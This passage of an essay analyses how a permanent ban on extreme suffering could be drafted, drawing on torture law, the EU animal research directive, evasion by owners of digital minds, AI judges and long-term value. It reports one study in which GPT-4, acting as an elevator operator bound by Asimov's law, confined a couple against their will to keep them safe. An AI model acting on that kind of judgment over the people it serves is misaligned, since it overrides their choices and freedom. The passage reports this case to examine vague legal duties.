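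In 2009, the department's ethics office concluded that two of the lawyers responsible for the 2002 advice, John Yoo and Jay Bybee, had committed professional misconduct. Among other criticisms, it called their reliance on the health laws unreasonable. Margolis, the official who reviewed the finding, declined to adopt it because he thought the office had failed to identify a clear standard that the lawyers had broken, though he didn't endorse their work. Anyone who leaves a threshold to experts should therefore also specify the experts' duties.

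### The European ceiling on animal suffering

The European Union directive on animal research forbids a procedure if the animal's pain or distress would be severe, would probably last a long time and would be impossible to relieve. A procedure falls outside the ban if any one of these three conditions is absent.

| What the animal experiences | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Severe pain that is brief and impossible to relieve | No |
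| Severe, long-lasting pain that drugs could relieve | No |
| Moderate, long-lasting pain that is impossible to relieve | No |
| Severe, long-lasting pain that is impossible to relieve | Yes, unless a government uses the safeguard clause |

The condition about relief may leave a loophole, because elsewhere the directive lets researchers withhold painkillers that are incompatible with the purpose of a procedure. A researcher might argue that the ban doesn't apply because a drug could relieve the pain, and then withhold the drug because it would spoil the results. The wording of the ban doesn't clearly rule out this argument, though an evaluator could reject it, and the directive separately requires anesthesia for serious injuries that may cause severe pain.

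The safeguard clause allows a national government to provisionally permit a forbidden procedure for "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". The government must immediately send its reasons and evidence to the European Commission, which can authorize the measure for a limited time or make the government revoke it. According to the Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024), no government used any of the directive's safeguard clauses in its first ten years, up to 2022.

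Severe procedures are nevertheless common. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) counts 703,461 severe uses of animals in the European Union and Norway in 2023, or 8.7 percent of about 8.08 million uses, down from 10.9 percent in 2018. *Assessing the severity of animal procedures*, a guide from EARA, an association that defends animal research, explains that the severe category also includes long-lasting moderate pain, so the category is wider than the ban. The European Union directive's examples of severe procedures include inescapable electric shocks, toxicity tests that end in death, and the prolonged isolation of dogs or monkeys.

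Researchers may have left the safeguard clause unused because they had given up the worst experiments, or because the three conditions are so narrow that hardly any experiment needs an exception. We can't tell which from the annual figures, because they don't show how long severe pain lasted or whether anyone could have relieved it.

Some severe suffering outside the ban appears to be avoidable. In 2023, laboratories produced antibodies in the abdominal fluid of mice in about 36,000 uses, 95 percent of which were severe. Almost all of this work took place in France. When laboratories produced antibodies in animals by other methods, only 0.2 percent of uses were severe. The products are not all the same, so these other methods may not always be a substitute.

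### What advanced technology adds

An owner of digital minds could evade a threshold in ways that interrogators and laboratories cannot. Each way exploits a different definition of the threshold.

| Evasion | Definition it exploits |
|---|---|
| Keeping a being just below the line for years | Peak intensity |
| Spreading suffering over many copies | Any limit that applies to each victim separately |
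| Erasing memories or restoring an earlier copy | Lasting harm, or the length of one episode |
| Designing a being to accept its agony | Unbearability, consent or a wish for relief |
| Inventing a new method | A closed list of causes |
| Letting the owner judge the severity | Any definition that relies on judgment or on the owner's instruments |

If a ban set its threshold at a peak intensity of 8, an owner could keep a mind at 7.9 indefinitely. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience almost three years of this suffering in a day.

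Drafters could limit how long each being may spend near the line, but the owner could then divide the work among copies. A thousand copies each spending an hour at 7.9 would together suffer for as long as one mind spending a thousand hours there. Whether this is evasion depends on whether suffering adds up across minds. A defender of the lexical view could say that the owner has avoided what matters most, though that view is least plausible close to a sharp line.

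Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2002 reading, mental suffering had to cause significant psychological harm that lasted "for months or even years". An owner could evade that test by restoring a mind from an earlier copy, which would leave it with no after-effects. Resets could also get around a minimum duration. If the ban covered only agony that lasted an hour, an owner might restore the mind every fifty minutes and claim that no episode had been long enough. A ban based on how the suffering feels at the time wouldn't have this loophole, since forgetting an ordeal doesn't undo it. But it would need records that the owner couldn't alter, because the victim couldn't testify about suffering it no longer remembered.

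A maker could defeat tests based on what the victim wants by engineering the victim's endorsement, for example by training a mind never to press a "Stop" button. Tests based on how intense the suffering feels, or on how far pain disrupts thought, are less vulnerable to this.

The hardest evasion to prevent by changing the definition is people classifying their own conduct as below the threshold. In 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that an interrogator who honestly believed he wouldn't cause severe pain lacked the intent to torture, even if his belief was unreasonable. It added that a jury would be unlikely to accept a very unreasonable belief as honest, but official advice that a method doesn't cause severe pain makes the belief seem more reasonable. A company could likewise design its own welfare test and rely on the result. A numerical threshold wouldn't prevent this if the company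 also calibrated the test.

### Calculating a safety margin

One remedy is to keep well below the line. Suppose the line is at 8 and the true intensity of suffering is normally distributed around the measured value, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who aims at 7.5 is one standard deviation below the line and will cross it about 16 percent of the time.

A safer target is 8 minus a margin, which is the standard deviation multiplied by the number of standard deviations that gives the chosen risk. For a risk of one in a thousand, that number is 3.09, so the target is 8 − (3.09 × 0.5), or about 6.45. The table gives targets for other risks, and for an instrument that is twice as accurate.

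| Chance of crossing the line | Standard deviations below it | Target if the error is 0.5 | Target if the error is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.00 | 7.50 | 7.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 6.83 | 7.41 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 6.45 | 7.22 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 5.62 | 6.81 |

Like any limit on individual risk, this margin would still allow many victims in a large population. If an owner ran a million minds at 6.45, about a thousand would cross the line. If the instrument had a fault that made every reading, say, half a point too low, about 18,000 would cross.

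The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which may understate how often very large errors occur. Nobody has the data to check this for digital minds. If each point near the top of the pain scale represents a larger increase in suffering than a point lower down, as the evidence discussed earlier suggests, a mind that crossed the line by half a point could suffer far more than we would expect from so small a difference.

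### Remedies and what they cost

Adding a margin barely reduces clarity if drafters simply replace 8 with 6.45. Owners would then aim just below 6.45, but the suffering there would be much milder. The drawback is that the ban would cover much more. For example, cluster headache patients on average rated labor, pancreatitis and kidney stones each below 8 but above 6.45.

Drafters could instead leave the line at 8 and require anyone who causes suffering to keep the chance of crossing it below one in a thousand. This would reward better measurement, since halving the measurement error would raise the permitted target to 7.22. It would also reward people for exaggerating their accuracy, and judges would have to evaluate statistics as well as pain.

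Limits on total exposure deal with long duration more directly. In the European Union directive's simple version, researchers may normally reuse an animal in place of a new one only if its earlier procedures were no worse than moderate, it has fully recovered, and the new procedure is not severe. They must also follow veterinary advice that considers the animal's lifetime experience. The directive allows exceptions for an animal that has been through one severe procedure, but the European Commission reports that no country granted one between 2018 and 2022.

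A permanent ban could use several limits, such as an hour above 7 and a day above 6 over a being's whole life. Nobody would then have to decide how many hours of mild pain equal an hour of agony, but judges would need to know what counts as one being. If each restored copy started with a fresh allowance, owners could avoid the limits by restoring more copies. The rule could be corrected to prevent this, but each correction would make it harder to understand. Counting all copies of one original together would help until owners began making slightly different originals. Counting every mind an owner runs would close that gap too, but a large hospital could then exceed the limits simply by treating many digital patients.

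An anti-avoidance clause, like those in many tax codes, could forbid arrangements whose main purpose is to get the benefits of extreme suffering while staying within the ban. It could cover methods that nobody foresaw, including new ways to divide or reset minds. But everyone who obeys a threshold tries to stay below it, including a careful nurse. To tell evasion from ordinary compliance, judges could ask whether the person would cause more suffering if the law allowed it, as an interrogator probably would and the nurse would not. They could also ask whether the arrangement has any other use. Resetting a mind every fifty minutes for no technical reason looks like evasion, whatever the owner says about his aims. Even with these tests, people could no longer tell from the threshold alone whether their conduct was legal, and a hostile government could accuse almost anyone of avoidance. The clause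 is safest if it applies only to people who use suffering as an end or a means, since they have the least claim to know exactly how far they may go.

Independent classification would keep the ban's wording simple, because someone with no stake in the result would apply it. European practice is only partly independent. Researchers estimate the severity of their own procedures, and a public or private body then assigns the category. The European Commission lists 363 bodies that evaluate projects in the European Union and Norway. Eleven of the responsible bodies in Belgium operate within a research establishment. The Commission warns that having many authorities raises the risk of inconsistent decisions, especially where each handles few cases. Classifiers also need to see what happens in practice, but eight countries carried out no unannounced inspections in 2022.

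A single classifier would be more consistent. Drafters could forbid it to take money or instructions from anyone who benefits from the suffering, and could let the victims' representatives appeal. Its decisions about new kinds of minds would still be hard to predict until it had published enough rulings. An archived AI judge like the one MacAskill describes could apply the same standard everywhere, but if it underestimated pain in some kind of mind, it would repeat that mistake everywhere.

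## Precise wording against wide coverage

If a ban is worded exactly, people know what they may do, but it may leave out suffering that its own supporters would want to stop. Leaving new kinds of minds to a classifier's judgment gives up some precision to cover beings the ban's drafters never imagined.

### Rules, standards and misfits

Most rules only roughly match their purpose. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a restaurant rule, "No dogs allowed", whose purpose is presumably to stop animals from disturbing diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't cover bears or pigs. A permanent ban on causing agony would be over-inclusive if it closed burn wards. It would be under-inclusive if it protected only "a person" and a digital mind didn't count as one.

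A waiter could treat a no-dogs rule as a rule of thumb and let a guide dog in. Schauer argues that a rule constrains people only insofar as they follow its wording even when that gives the wrong result. He cites *United States v. Locke*, in which a statute required people to file a document "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline, although the wording was obviously a drafting mistake. Supporters of an absolute ban on torture want some of this rigidity, because every interrogator will say that his case is the exception. Schauer notes that even someone who saw nothing wrong with torturing torturers might support a ban on all torture, because a total ban could protect everyone else better.

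*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but leave a judge to decide afterwards what a standard such as "drive safely" requires. A ban on giving prisoners electric shocks is therefore a rule, while a ban on treating them cruelly is a standard.

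A ban can be wide without being vague. "Cause no pain to anyone" is extremely wide but fairly precise, while the United Nations convention's ban on inflicting "severe" pain is narrow and vague. Width and precision conflict in practice because hardly anyone wants the simple wide ban. Supporters of a wide ban add exceptions for surgery, childbirth and honest criticism, which bring in vague words like "necessary" and "reasonable".

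### What permanence changes

A numerical pain threshold could change in meaning over time. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a sum worth far more in 1791 than it is today. Pain ratings could shift too, because people rate pain by comparing it with the worst they can imagine. If medicine made severe pain rare, they might give an 8 to what patients today would call a 5. A ban that began at 8 would then forbid much more than it did when it was written, even with the same wording.

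Vague terms, such as the "lawful sanctions" exempted by the United Nations convention, can also change in meaning. Participants at an expert seminar recorded in the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Definition of Torture* (2001) agreed that a punishment is lawful only if it meets international norms as well as national law. A single world government could make that safeguard meaningless, because there might be no independent international law left.

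Even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly today may fit badly in circumstances that nobody could have imagined, a problem that philosophers of law call open texture. Minds that can be copied, paused or merged are likely to produce many such circumstances. When an ordinary law fits a new case badly, judges can apply it as written and leave the legislature to fix it. The legislature couldn't change a permanent ban, so only judges could adapt it, which would in effect give them the power to amend it.

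Schauer thinks the important question about such power is who should have it. The Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if thirty-five would now serve the rule's purpose better, Congress may not apply that age instead, because the Constitution doesn't give it the authority to revise the rule. The problem is harder for a permanent ban. If no one can revise the ban, its mistakes last forever, but a judge with the power to revise it could weaken it while claiming to interpret it.

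### Two tiers of torture law

The United Nations Convention against Torture deals with uncertainty about severity by imposing a full set of duties for torture and a weaker set, in Article 16, for cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that does not amount to torture.

| What the convention expressly requires of states | Torture | Other cruel treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Take steps to prevent it | Yes | Yes |
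| Train officials, review interrogation rules, investigate and hear complaints | Yes | Yes |
| Accept no emergency as a justification | Yes | No |
| Make it a crime, and prosecute or extradite suspects | Yes | No |
| Send nobody to a country where they would be in danger of it | Yes | No |
| Keep statements obtained by it out of court | Yes | No |

This arrangement keeps the heaviest duties for the acts that people most agree about, while still protecting other victims. Its weakness is that so much depends on where the line between the tiers is drawn. Most experts at the Association for the Prevention of Torture's seminar thought states should avoid creating such a hierarchy. They found severity hard to judge objectively because the same treatment affects victims differently. Purpose seemed a better test, but an investigator may have to guess what the torturer was thinking. The experts also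 advised against adding to the convention's list of purposes, in case a longer list excluded any purpose it didn't mention.

The lawyer Malcolm Evans suggested to the seminar that definitions should vary with their purpose. A criminal court needs a crime to be defined exactly before it can convict someone. Inspectors who visit prisons to prevent abuse don't need to decide whether conditions in a cell amount to torture or only to inhuman treatment, and arguing about it could delay their access to people in danger. A permanent ban could likewise use an exact definition for punishment and a looser one for inspection and rescue.

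### One absolute ban on both

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" equally, and states can't suspend either ban even in war. In *Gäfgen v. Germany*, police had threatened to torture a kidnapper to learn where the child he had taken was. The European Court of Human Rights classed the threats as inhuman treatment, which was enough to violate Article 3. For the same reason, the five British interrogation methods mentioned earlier remained illegal even though the court ruled that they weren't torture.

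Critics doubt that a ban containing a word like "degrading" can be absolute, since judges must consider the circumstances to decide what is degrading. Mavronicola (2021), in *Torture, Inhumanity and Degradation under Article 3 of the ECHR*, replies that they are confusing whether anything can override the right with what the right contains. Nothing can override an absolute right, but judges still have to work out what it contains. She proposes three requirements for doing this legitimately.

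- **Guidance:** The interpretation must be general and clear enough for people to follow.
- **Relevance:** The reasons behind it must concern the wrong that the right forbids.
- **No displacement:** It must not let outside considerations defeat the right under another name.

A judge may therefore ask whether an act offended the victim's religious beliefs, because that affects how degrading it was, but not whether the act produced useful information. Mavronicola also requires good faith and treats the US torture memoranda as a classic failure of it.

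Her approach also helps with omissions. A state's duty to protect people from ill-treatment requires it to search for a kidnapped child, but never includes torturing the kidnapper or putting surveillance cameras in every home. These limits are part of the duty itself, so no judge has to decide that the kidnapper's right outweighs the child's.

This works well for keeping benefits out of the definition of torture, but it is harder to apply to a poor country's prisons. If judges may consider the country's lack of money, they seem to let an outside consideration excuse agony, but if they may not, the country breaks the ban whatever it does. Mavronicola accepts reasonableness as a limit on duties to protect, but judges then face the same difficulty in deciding what is reasonable. The wider a ban is, the more often judges will face such cases, and the harder it will be to tell interpretation from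 weighing.

She also distinguishes torture from other ill-treatment mainly by the torturer's control, intention and purpose, and less by how much the victim suffers. That suits a human rights court, but a ban that exists because of how agony feels would need to draw the line by intensity, which is much harder to assess.

### Arguments for a narrow ban

A narrow ban is easier to agree on. People who disagree about meat, assisted dying and digital minds can still agree that nobody should burn a person alive for entertainment. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that vague wording can win agreement too, because each side can read its own meaning into the text. But vague wording only postpones the dispute until a judge decides it, and under a permanent ban the losing side could never repeal the result.

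Wide bans can also produce readings that nobody intended. In an experiment that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or, through inaction, allow them to come to harm. After hearing that a deadly virus was spreading outside, it locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because confinement might now do more harm. A newer model might have let them go at once, but the problem lies partly in the law, because a duty to prevent all harm can support either decision.

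A wide ban also gives a malicious ruler more pretexts for prosecution, since nearly every protest, strike or newspaper investigation distresses someone. If the ban covered only torture, he would find it much harder to use against a journalist.

A narrow ban obviously leaves out most suffering, including nearly all the pain of the lame chickens described earlier. It may also make its drafters' oversights permanent. Article 1 of the United Nations convention reflects a view of torture as something officials do to prisoners, often during questioning. In 2001, experts at the Geneva seminar still disagreed about whether rape automatically had the kind of purpose that torture requires, even though the survivors from the former Yugoslavia had found rape extremely distressing. If the world had permanently adopted the understanding of torture common in 1950, people might still be trying to fit rape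 into it.

Blind spots are a strong objection to permanently limiting what a ban can cover, but a weaker objection to having a narrow permanent ban, because a society can use other laws to address wrongs it recognizes later.

### Consistent and correct AI judges

If preserved AI judges could apply a vague standard consistently, drafters could have wide coverage without unpredictable verdicts. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that they could. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured his passenger in a crash, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas law would cap her damages for pain and similar losses at $250,000, while Nebraska law would allow the full $750,000.

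Some versions of the case used a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others used a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time under both, while the human judges did so 52 percent of the time. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had already found that GPT-4o followed precedent in a war crimes case and was mostly unaffected by how sympathetic the defendant was, which influenced professional judges more.

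However, the standard in the car crash case was settled by precedents, which indicated that the state with the most significant relationship was the one where both people lived. No precedents establish what counts as agony in a new kind of mind. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that some human judges may have been using the discretion that a standard gives them, and that departures from formal law may help the law develop.

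An AI judge this strict would be useful for refusing exceptions to a ban on torture, even when the story behind the request is sympathetic. But it might also deny protection to a new kind of victim because the text says "person", just as the Supreme Court enforced the mistaken deadline.

When the meaning of a term is disputed, models have been less reliable. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal language and found that their answers varied with the form of the question. Stronger models may be more reliable, and drafters can also help. A study by He and colleagues tested two remedies, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling AI judges which method of interpretation to use, on 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations with chatbots. Both made a panel of AI judges agree significantly more often.

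But more agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. If half a panel thinks "harm" includes humiliation and half doesn't, rewriting the rule to mention only physical injury can produce perfect agreement, but the judges would then agree to exclude sham executions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in court. A model's answer to a contested legal question can look like a fact about language when it favors one side's values, and judges may stop considering the other readings.

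A preserved institution could put hard cases to a majority vote, as described earlier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) add in *AGI and Lock-In* that it could give each copy of its AI judge different information and have the copies discuss the case. Voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If eleven judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20 percent of the time when all eleven share the same flaw.

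In a comment on their post, Wei Dai imagines a civilization devoted to producing pleasure whose AI systems accept a mistaken argument about how to make it more efficiently, and none of them notices the mistake because they all reason alike. A civilization devoted to preventing agony could make the same kind of mistake about which minds feel it. Finnveden replies that a civilization could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many different people and AI systems review it. That would help most if the reviewers had very different origins, so drafters shouldn't rely on copies of one archived judge. Persistent disagreement among reviewers could be a reason to investigate a new mind before anyone runs it, rather than settle the question with a quick vote.

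### A small decision model

Suppose that 1,000 disputed practices reach the courts each year. In 100 of them somebody causes agony that the ban should forbid, and the other 900 are acceptable. Suppose also that wrongly permitting an agonizing practice does 10 units of harm, and wrongly forbidding an acceptable one does 1. If judges wrongly permit a share *p* of the agonizing practices and wrongly forbid a share *f* of the acceptable ones, the yearly harm from these errors is 1,000*p* + 900*f*.

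In an example with illustrative figures, a precise rule works well at first, but after 100 years a new kind of mind appears that the rule's wording mostly fails to cover. Judges applying a vague standard make more mistakes at first but adapt better.

| | Precise rule | Vague standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Error rates at first** | *p* = 10%, *f* = 2% | *p* = 15%, *f* = 10% |
| **Yearly cost at first** | 118 | 240 |
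| **Error rates with the new minds** | *p* = 60%, *f* = 2% | *p* = 20%, *f* = 10% |
| **Yearly cost with the new minds** | 618 | 290 |
| **Total over 1,000 years, with a 10% chance of repair each year** | 123,000 | 240,500 |
| **Total over 1,000 years, with no chance of repair** | 568,000 | 285,000 |

If the yearly chance of repair is 10 percent, lawmakers take ten years on average to bring the error rates back to where they began, and the precise rule is much better than the vague standard. If the chance is zero, the precise rule is about twice as bad. The precise rule is better as long as lawmakers repair it within about 270 years.

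The result also depends on how bad it is to wrongly permit agony compared with wrongly forbidding something acceptable. If it were less than about twice as bad, the precise rule would be better even without repair. Few supporters of a ban on torture would set the ratio that low.

Abuse is a more serious complication. Suppose a ruler might take control of the judges in year 100 and have them permit 90 percent of agonizing practices from then on. The loss under the vague standard would then be 990 a year. If exact wording prevented such abuse completely, the precise rule would be better once the chance of a takeover exceeded about 45 percent. But exact wording wouldn't prevent it completely, because a ruler who controls the judges could also make them misread plain words, though more people would notice.

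### A fixed core with a revisable outer layer

Drafters could make a narrow, precise ban permanent and put wider protections in ordinary law, which later generations can change. In the model, if lawmakers extended the wider protections to the new minds within ten years, the total harm would be 123,000, the same as under a repairable precise rule. If they never did, it would be 568,000, no worse than with the permanent ban alone. This combination does better than a permanent vague standard if the chance that lawmakers extend the protections is above about 64 percent.

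This fits a broader argument by Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. They note that institutions tend to reproduce themselves, so early choices constrain later ones. They suggest making institutions "better at getting better", for example by letting them experiment and learn, since people can't predict well which institutions the distant future will need. A revisable outer layer allows this because legislators could try different rules for digital minds in different places and keep the ones that work.

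A later government could repeal the outer layer, leaving victims of everything short of torture unprotected. Drafters could reduce this risk by making some procedures permanent, such as a duty to investigate whether new kinds of minds suffer and to publish the findings, while leaving the substance of the protections open to change. A government could still ignore the findings, but publishing them would make it harder to claim it didn't know.

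The layers also don't help if the core forbids too much, because an ordinary law can add protection to a permanent ban but can't create an exception to it. This is a reason not to forbid in the core any conduct that a decent society might one day need.

### A rule that may only grow

Another design lets later generations widen the permanent ban but never narrow it. Victims added later could be protected as strongly as the original ones, and no later ruler could take that protection away. The design suits people who think leaving someone out would be the worst mistake.

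If the ban could be widened but never narrowed, a mistaken addition would be permanent. If the chance of adding a bad clause were 1 percent per century, the chance of adding at least one in 10,000 years would be about 63 percent. One generation of zealots could forbid painful medicine, sport or parenthood forever. A ruler who couldn't repeal the ban might also widen it until nobody could obey it, and then choose whom to prosecute.

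Some additions could weaken the original ban. For example, a duty to prevent agony by any means might require torture. Drafters could avoid this by adopting Mavronicola's principle that a duty to protect never requires violating the ban.

They could also make every addition begin as ordinary law and become permanent only after several generations had confirmed it. This long trial period would expose most unworkable clauses, but it would leave new victims with weaker protection in the meantime. Additions should apply only to later conduct, since it would be unfair to punish people for breaking a rule that didn't yet exist.

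The safest one-way change would probably be to extend the core's protection to more kinds of beings. If a society mistakenly applied a ban on deliberate agony to machines that feel nothing, people would lose little, because they rarely need to treat a machine in ways that would be torture if it could feel. Lowering the threshold of severity, or extending the ban to side effects and omissions, could restrict ordinary life much more, so those changes belong in the outer layer, where a later generation can reverse them.

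## How much each scope would constrain the future

A permanent ban would bind every later generation, so its drafters need to know what each scope would forbid. A ban on deliberately causing agony would barely affect ordinary life, but a ban on all suffering, including suffering that people only allow, would make almost all ordinary activities illegal.

### The completed grid

The table shows how each of the six scopes would treat five activities, assuming that creating a being counts as causing the pain it will foreseeably feel, and that the ban allows some small risk. "Safeguards" means an activity is legal with precautions such as pain relief or a limit on risk. "On hold" means it is illegal while the same resources could relieve suffering that the ban covers.

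| Scope | Having children | Medicine | Wild nature | Space settlement | Large digital populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extreme, intended only** | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free, except for torture |
| **Extreme, foreseen as well** | Safeguards | Safeguards | Free to leave alone | Safeguards; forbidden with wild animals | Safeguards |
| **Extreme, allowed as well** | On hold | Pain relief compulsory | Forbidden to leave alone | On hold, except for rescue | On hold, except for rescue |
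| **All, intended only** | Free | Forbidden if pain or fear is the means | Free, except for control by fear | Free | Forbidden to train minds through distress |
| **All, foreseen as well** | Forbidden | Forbidden unless painless | Free to leave alone | Forbidden unless settlers can't suffer | Forbidden unless the minds can't suffer |
| **All, allowed as well** | Forbidden | No legal option if treatment hurts | Forbidden to leave alone | Forbidden unless settlers can't suffer | Forbidden unless the minds can't suffer |

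Under the narrowest scope, parents, doctors and settlers could carry on as before. The ban would mainly burden people who run digital minds, because they would have to accept inspections.

A ban on all intended suffering would forbid more than it appears to. Exposure therapy uses fear as a means of treating a phobia, and an electric fence controls cattle by hurting them. Fines and prison sentences deter people partly because they are unpleasant, so the ban would forbid deterrent punishment, even for breaking the ban. The state could still confine offenders comfortably. Anything harsher would need an exception like the one for "lawful sanctions" in the United Nations Convention against Torture, and later lawmakers could stretch that exception.

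If the ban on extreme suffering also covered side effects, most activities would need safeguards, but few would be forbidden outright. Stocking a new planet with wild animals would be forbidden, because some of them would certainly die in agony. Other settlements could go ahead with safeguards only if the ban tolerated some risk. As Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* points out, nobody can completely remove the danger that settling space leads to a dystopia, so a zero-tolerance rule would forbid all space settlement.

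The entries marked "on hold" result from an unlimited duty to rescue. While any preventable agony remained, a couple could spend the money needed to raise a child on relieving that agony instead. If the ban instead required each society to spend, say, a tenth of its resources on rescue, the activities on hold would become legal again under safeguards, and the duty would work like a tax.

### Small shares of a vast future

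In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future could be wonderful and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in that series, he and Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They measure value with gambles, so a future has less than half that value if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better.

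If value is total welfare, a civilization's size greatly affects its value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Vinding cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could sustain at least 10³⁴ years of human life. A ban that reduced this by a thousandth would mean 10³¹ fewer years of life, about as many as today's population would live in a billion trillion years.

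Even a very large future could lose much of its value under a ban on all suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, just as the best moments of a life can be far better than ordinary ones. If the best lives included some pain, the ban would rule them out, and a larger number of slightly duller lives might not make up for the loss.

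They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a ban lowered three such factors by 1 percent each, 97 percent of the value would remain, but if it lowered each by 20 percent, only 51 percent would remain. A ban on all foreseen suffering could easily cause the larger loss, since it would control parenthood and exclude many kinds of minds. These figures assume that the factors multiply. If more of one factor could make up for less of another, the loss would be smaller.

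Someone can also reject the gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, on their view, many futures that seem truly wonderful would be worse, even if guaranteed, than a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. They add that choosing the gamble might still be wrong. A reader who finds even the comparison absurd has reason to think that a ban which leaves a large, happy civilization intact sacrifices much less value than these figures imply.

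*No Easy Eutopia* lists both tolerating too much suffering and forbidding the most valuable goods as possible catastrophes, so it doesn't favor going without a ban.

### The Astronomical Atrocity Problem

Vinding asks whether extremely happy lives for 99.999999 percent of 10³² people could justify lives full of extreme suffering for the other 10²⁴, which is over a hundred trillion times as many people as are alive today. He calls this kind of question the Astronomical Atrocity Problem. Allowing extreme suffering for even a tiny share of people could permit far more of it than the Earth could physically hold.

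The ratio is the same as for one tormented person in a country of 100 million. Anyone who thinks such a country is worth having needs a reason to change their mind when both numbers grow by the same factor. One reason could be that each new victim's suffering is as bad as the first's, while each new happy life adds less than the one before. Without such a reason, the huge numbers make the problem more vivid but add little to the argument against the small country.

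The 10²⁴ people in Vinding's example could suffer as a by-product of an economy, without anyone intending it. The narrowest ban, which covers only intended suffering, would then protect none of them.

He sees little moral difference between causing agony and allowing it. Few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant an hour of torture for someone else, yet refusing to give up a hundred dollars to prevent that torture has practically the same result. This reasoning supports a ban that covers omissions.

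Writers who give priority to suffering often ask for less. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, say that their main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort, so they have little reason to want the lower row of the grid. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects space settlement to increase total suffering even if human values guide it. But because many other people care deeply about settling space, he would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safety measures. This is much closer to the grid's "safeguards" entries than to its "forbidden" ones.

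### If value levels off

Perhaps the second billion happy galaxies add less value than the first. If so, it matters how people count the bad things. Suppose a happy society in one solar system already achieves half of the highest possible value. A civilization spread across all 10²² reachable stars would then be very close to the maximum, and a ban that removed 99 percent of that civilization would lose almost no value.

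But if that civilization put one part in 10²² of its resources into bad things, it would be using a solar system's worth of resources on them. If the bad things were counted separately on the same curve, they would cancel half of the highest possible value. On this view, even a very restrictive ban on extreme suffering could be worthwhile.

Someone could instead subtract the bad from the good and then apply the curve to the difference, in which case the suffering would barely affect the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less natural, because it implies that adding one happy solar system to a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happy ones, would produce a mostly great future. If the maximum applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is probably so small that its value is again roughly proportional to its size.

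Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, proposes that the total value of similar experiences levels off as their number grows. MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to a color wheel lit by many small lamps. Each happy experience brightens its own spot and the area nearby, but another copy of the same experience adds little to a spot that is already bright.

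In the draft's toy model, a region with *x* units of welfare reaches *x*/(*x* + 1) of its maximum value. With 99 units, it reaches 99 percent. If a ban removed 60 percent of that welfare, 39.6 units would be left and the region would still reach 97.5 percent. But emptying one of ten equally important regions would remove about a tenth of the total value.

The view therefore implies that limiting the number of minds would lose less value, and excluding whole kinds of minds would lose more. It doesn't make a near-best future easier to reach. In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: some responses*, MacAskill says that even a joyful and very diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained human-inspired lives but no AI or alien-like ones. A permanent halt to creating digital minds could then be among the clauses of a ban that lose the most value, while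 inspecting those minds would lose far less.

A ban on all suffering might not empty many regions. MacAskill leans toward counting experiences rather than lives, and he would treat a headache and a creative insight that happen together as two experiences, so people could keep the insights without the headaches. More would be lost if some goods, such as succeeding at something hard, can't exist without pain. He also prefers a version of the view in which copies keep nearly their full value until their numbers become enormous, so the view changes little for small populations.

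The draft of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026) leaves open how to treat suffering. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, another victim of torture adds almost nothing bad once enough similar torture exists. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and he regards the difficulty of handling very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view. Tobias Häberli, commenting on the forum version, objects that torture is no less bad for its victim because similar torture has already happened. Häberli is right, and a ban justified only by a total in which suffering levels off would matter least in the worst futures. If suffering instead adds up without limit while happiness levels off, preventing vast amounts of suffering can take priority even when the chance of it is tiny.

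### Rights

On rights-based views, a loss matters mainly if it wrongs somebody. Possible settlers who never exist have no claim to be created, so the loss of 10³¹ years of life may wrong no one. On these views, the narrowest ban sacrifices almost nothing, because nobody has a right to torture.

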